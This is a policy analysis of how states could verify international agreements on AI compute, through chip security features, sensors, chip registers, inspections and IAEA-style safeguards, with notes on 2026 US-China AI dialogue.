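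The sovereignty objection is the hardest to answer. A host country that recognizes foreign audits gives up some control over its own territory, and the largest chip supplier will have the most influence over the standard. But Malaysia would lack full control even without a common standard, since its planned disclosure law already depends on a US list of chips. A common standard could at least entitle it to advance notice of changes and a chance to object.

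How useful such rights are depends on whether Malaysia has any bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosts have considerable power, because companies that have already paid for a building are easier to inspect and negotiate with. They suggest that taking even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute offline would do real damage, if a country could credibly do it. But making that threat would hurt Malaysia, since operators could send their next chips elsewhere. Control over access to the buildings gives it better leverage, because American inspectors can't enter them without its consent. It could offer regular joint inspections in return for faster licenses and the list of incoming chips that Johari has asked Washington for.

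## Verifying data centers held by rival states

Joint inspections in Malaysia could work because the Malaysian government has little reason to hide a tenant's chips. Verification is much harder if the host state may want to deceive inspectors, because most of the evidence that helps against a dishonest company comes from parties the state can instruct. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before the other had seen its safety tests. American inspectors in Inner Mongolia and Chinese inspectors in Virginia would each depend on a host government that runs the customs service, can pressure the power company and decides who gets a visa. That government could forge import records, alter meter readings or delay a visit until the servers were gone.

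*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check whether a state's declarations about its data centers are true, and they have to establish that the state has no undeclared ones. Visiting declared sites can't accomplish the second task. The working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers computing jobs that use thousands of chips for several months.

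### Checking declared data centers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, once fully built, should be enough to verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeats one would still have to defeat the other five. The entries on secrets are inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | What it would show | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Which code, model and data the chip used | Basic versions are common, but none is proven against a state | Everything the chip processes, if the analysis leaks |
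| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared job | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip | Weights and code in transit |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-runs of jobs | Whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Key methods and the trusted computers don't exist yet | Code and data for the repeated parts |
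| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Could start soon | Whatever the employee knows, relevant or not |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon | The same, if questions stray |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepts find | Already in use | Unlimited, since the host doesn't consent |

Signed records from the chip would give the most detail, but rival states would also suspect the chip's manufacturer. China would be unlikely to accept records from an Nvidia chip as evidence of what happened in an American data center, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip in China.

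The sensor layer avoids relying on the chip. One version of it would work like this:

1. During training, the operator gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint it saves.
2. After the training run, the inspectors pick a few intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. A separate cluster that both states trust repeats those intervals with the same code and data.
4. The inspectors compare the resulting models with the fingerprints.
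5. Sensors estimate how much computing the whole site did, and the inspectors subtract the jobs they have confirmed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes the goal of this accounting as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unexplained. At 40% utilization, these would yield about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, so a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months.

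But an operator could cheat by understating how efficiently its declared job runs. It might claim that the job occupies every chip at 30% utilization, while running it at 40% on three-quarters of them. The re-run would confirm the declared model, and the remaining 25,000 chips could secretly perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently the job could have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with the risk that an operator might design its code and data to fool the re-run. Even when the operator is honest, the re-run may not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

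The trusted cluster is another obstacle, because it would hold parts of one state's most valuable model while specialists from the other state checked that nobody had tampered with the machines.

Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on network speed especially promising for sites that only run finished models. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for text answers but not for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so the method exposes few secrets. It is weaker against reinforcement learning, because the limited groups could generate answers for a cluster elsewhere to train on.

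If the agreement requires safety tests, inspectors also have to know that the tested model is the one in use. Confidential computing could run only code that both sides had approved and compare the tested model's fingerprint with the deployed model's. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this against a well-funded state, but they point out that human access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away if the host let them in.

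### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would enclose every AI chip in a sealed case with a second, secure processor that monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. The secure processor can count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, or stop the chip from connecting to other chips. If someone opens the case, the device destroys the chip. The guarantee is flexible because the states could later change the secure processor's rules without replacing the hardware.

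Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic and classifies such metering as still needing research, citing an assessment that found no working prototype. The secure processor is also a single point of failure, and the published literature doesn't address how much it would slow the AI chip. Another design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of an H100 but have no common enclosure to protect them.

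Both sides would have to trust the secure processor. The inspecting state would worry that the host had altered it to hide secret training, and the host would worry about a back door through which the other state could steal its models or switch off its data centers. China raised similar suspicions about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

Open designs would help, and Ansari mentions two that engineers could build on, OpenTitan and Caliptra. But a factory might not follow the published design, so each state could pick finished processors at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the design. Doing this reliably is another of the research problems that Baker and colleagues list.

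Suppose a factory makes 100,000 secure processors and each state examines 300. If 1% have a back door that examiners can recognize, each state has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% have it, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling therefore protects the inspecting state better than the host, because hiding a large training run would take thousands of altered processors. A single altered processor could be enough to leak one of the host's models, so the host would also want to control each processor's connection to the outside and read everything it sends out.

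Whoever can send an update that changes the rules could also shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This prevents one side from abusing the system, but it also lets a violator veto its own punishment.

### Finding undeclared data centers

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, but data centers are becoming harder to find as developers get better at training one model across many small sites.

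Production records have to be very accurate to be useful, though. If a factory made 12.5 million chips and inspectors believed the owner's claim that 80% worked, they would expect 10 million usable chips. If 81% actually worked, 125,000 usable chips would be missing from their count. Inspectors should therefore count finished chips as they leave the packaging plant and watch workers destroy the rejects. They could compare the total with deliveries of the special memory that AI chips need, which also comes from only a few firms.

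A chip register would work best for chips made in Taiwan, where neither rival controls the factory. It would be less reliable for chips made in China, because those factories are on the territory of a state that might be cheating. Existing chips are also a problem, because companies sold millions before any register existed and smugglers moved some of them. A complete Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled chips, so Beijing would have a reason to file a false one from the start unless Washington promised not to punish the companies involved.

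Satellites are good at finding very large sites, such as one with 100,000 H100s, which draw about 128 megawatts before cooling. But a state could divide the chips among 25 sites that draw about 5 megawatts each and look like ordinary factories. It could also put a larger cluster next to an aluminum smelter, which already uses hundreds of megawatts. Infrared images show waste heat, but not whether it comes from computers, and a site could release much of it into a river. The state may own the power company, so its electricity statistics are weak evidence.

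Spies and defectors can find facilities that cameras miss. An Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before inspectors knew about it. However, intelligence can be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A government also often can't show its evidence without exposing the source, so other countries have to decide which rival to believe.

Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 500 people know about a hidden cluster and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If careful staff selection lowers each person's chance to 0.05%, the total falls to 22%. The Soviet Union shows that a total this low is plausible. It employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such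 weapons, and Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

### A 1% error in 10 million chips

How accurate would the accounts have to be? Assume that a state has chips equal in performance to 10 million H100s. The number is only an illustration, not an estimate of any country's stock. If the accounts are wrong by 1%, the state could hide

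10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 chips.

At 40% utilization they would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hidden chips | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Accounts wrong by 0.1% | 10,000 | 289 days |
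| Total stock of 20 million | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 20% utilization, because the chips are scattered | 100,000 | 58 days |
| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 100,000 | 14 days |
| Threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 289 days |

To ensure that a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least a year, inspectors can't lose track of more than about 8,000 chips, or 0.08% of the stock. The hypothetical Malaysian data center holds about that many. The limit becomes harder to meet as the stock grows, because 8,000 chips become a smaller share of the total.

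Broken chips alone could exceed that limit. If 3% of the chips failed each year, the state would report 300,000 as scrap, and inspectors would have to examine them to confirm they no longer worked.

The 29-day figure is too pessimistic in some respects. Most of the missing chips may be in warehouses or missing only from the records. To build a secret cluster, the state would have to collect, connect and power them without anyone noticing. If development takes two to four times the compute of the final run, as Egan and Heim estimate, the project would last between 58 and 116 days. Still, inspectors who visit once a year could easily arrive after it had ended.

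### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country first declares its nuclear material and facilities, much as it would declare chips and data centers under a similar system for AI. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity. These amounts don't change much because they depend on physics, but there is no comparable number of chips because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same hardware.

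Inspectors then compare the country's accounts with what they find. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so their accounts can in principle be more accurate than those for loose nuclear material. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times what the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as a significant quantity.

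Between inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved nuclear material. This works because plutonium has to leave its sealed container to be used in a bomb. These tools would be much less useful in a data center, because someone can use a chip to break an AI agreement without moving it from its rack, and a camera in the data hall would show nothing unusual.

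The International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider access rights after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program alongside its declared sites. To look for undeclared work, its inspectors wipe surfaces and analyze the dust, since uranium enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to remove. Training an AI model leaves no such particles, and the operator can erase the logs, use the chips for other work, and carry the model away on a drive.

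The International Atomic Energy Agency also tries to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the country could turn it into a weapon. For separated plutonium, its goal is to detect the diversion within one month, about as long as the 100,000 hidden chips would need to train a model. But recovering the plutonium removes the danger, while a state that surrenders its hidden chips may keep copies of the model it trained on them.

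Detection doesn't guarantee a response. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency can refer such cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action.

They are also recognized nuclear powers, so the IAEA inspects only facilities that they have volunteered. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles may be a closer precedent for AI. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors lived near each other's factories and checked what left them. Similar teams could count chips at packaging plants. Missiles were easier to verify, though, because the treaty banned whole classes of them, while an AI agreement would allow the chips and forbid some of their uses.

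Ansari draws a more modest lesson from the IAEA, that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering but doesn't have to make it impossible. This standard is sensible if the other state can respond before the violator benefits from the tampering.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they are not publicly known to have discussed verifying compute. They held a first dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com,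 2026), are nearly identical and promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel wasn't working yet in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly.

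Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this agreement, Udinmwen notes (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). No separate November session of the dialogue seems to have become public, so the Shenzhen talks may have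 been the promised exchange.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and aren't arms control. It compares them to the voluntary measures Cold War rivals used to try to avoid misunderstandings. Even the incident channel needs information that governments may lack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that no US federal law specifically requires this. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

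Chips are a particularly difficult subject because the two governments are in a dispute over them. The US rule on remote access appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's account of the meeting didn't mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A Chinese official who handed over a list of data centers today would have to assume that the US Commerce Department would use it to enforce export controls.

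Research on verification is ahead of diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn shared goals into claims that each country could check. According to the paper, the possible mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

### Is adequate verification near?

Some useful verification methods already exist. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and interview employees, and the chip supply chain is still concentrated enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart conclude that, given enough political will and access, states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon. Verification also doesn't have to be perfect. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a cheating state would have only a 12.5% chance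 of escaping all three. Governments that feared a catastrophe might accept those odds, and they might grant inspectors access that they refuse today.

The opposing case rests mostly on the technical layers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research progresses substantially. After that research, developing the mechanisms and replacing old chips would take years, and chip production may spread to more countries in the meantime. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. The three methods in the optimistic calculation may not be independent, since a state that controls the staff can also prepare them for interviews and turn away inspectors.

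Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants to verify. If both governments wanted it, an agreement to declare large data centers and let each other count the chips in them could be verified within a year or two. An agreement on what those chips may compute is probably at least several years away, because it needs devices that nobody has yet tested against a determined state. A ban on secret training is harder still, because it requires both kinds of checks and a nearly complete count of the world's chips.

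Some of the delay is avoidable. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for teams that try to defeat the proposed devices. The two governments could each put a few hundred ordinary chips in a hall, fit them with sensors that both had inspected, and pay engineers from both countries to try to defeat the sensors. The chips would hold no valuable models, so neither side would risk much. Neither government has announced such a test.
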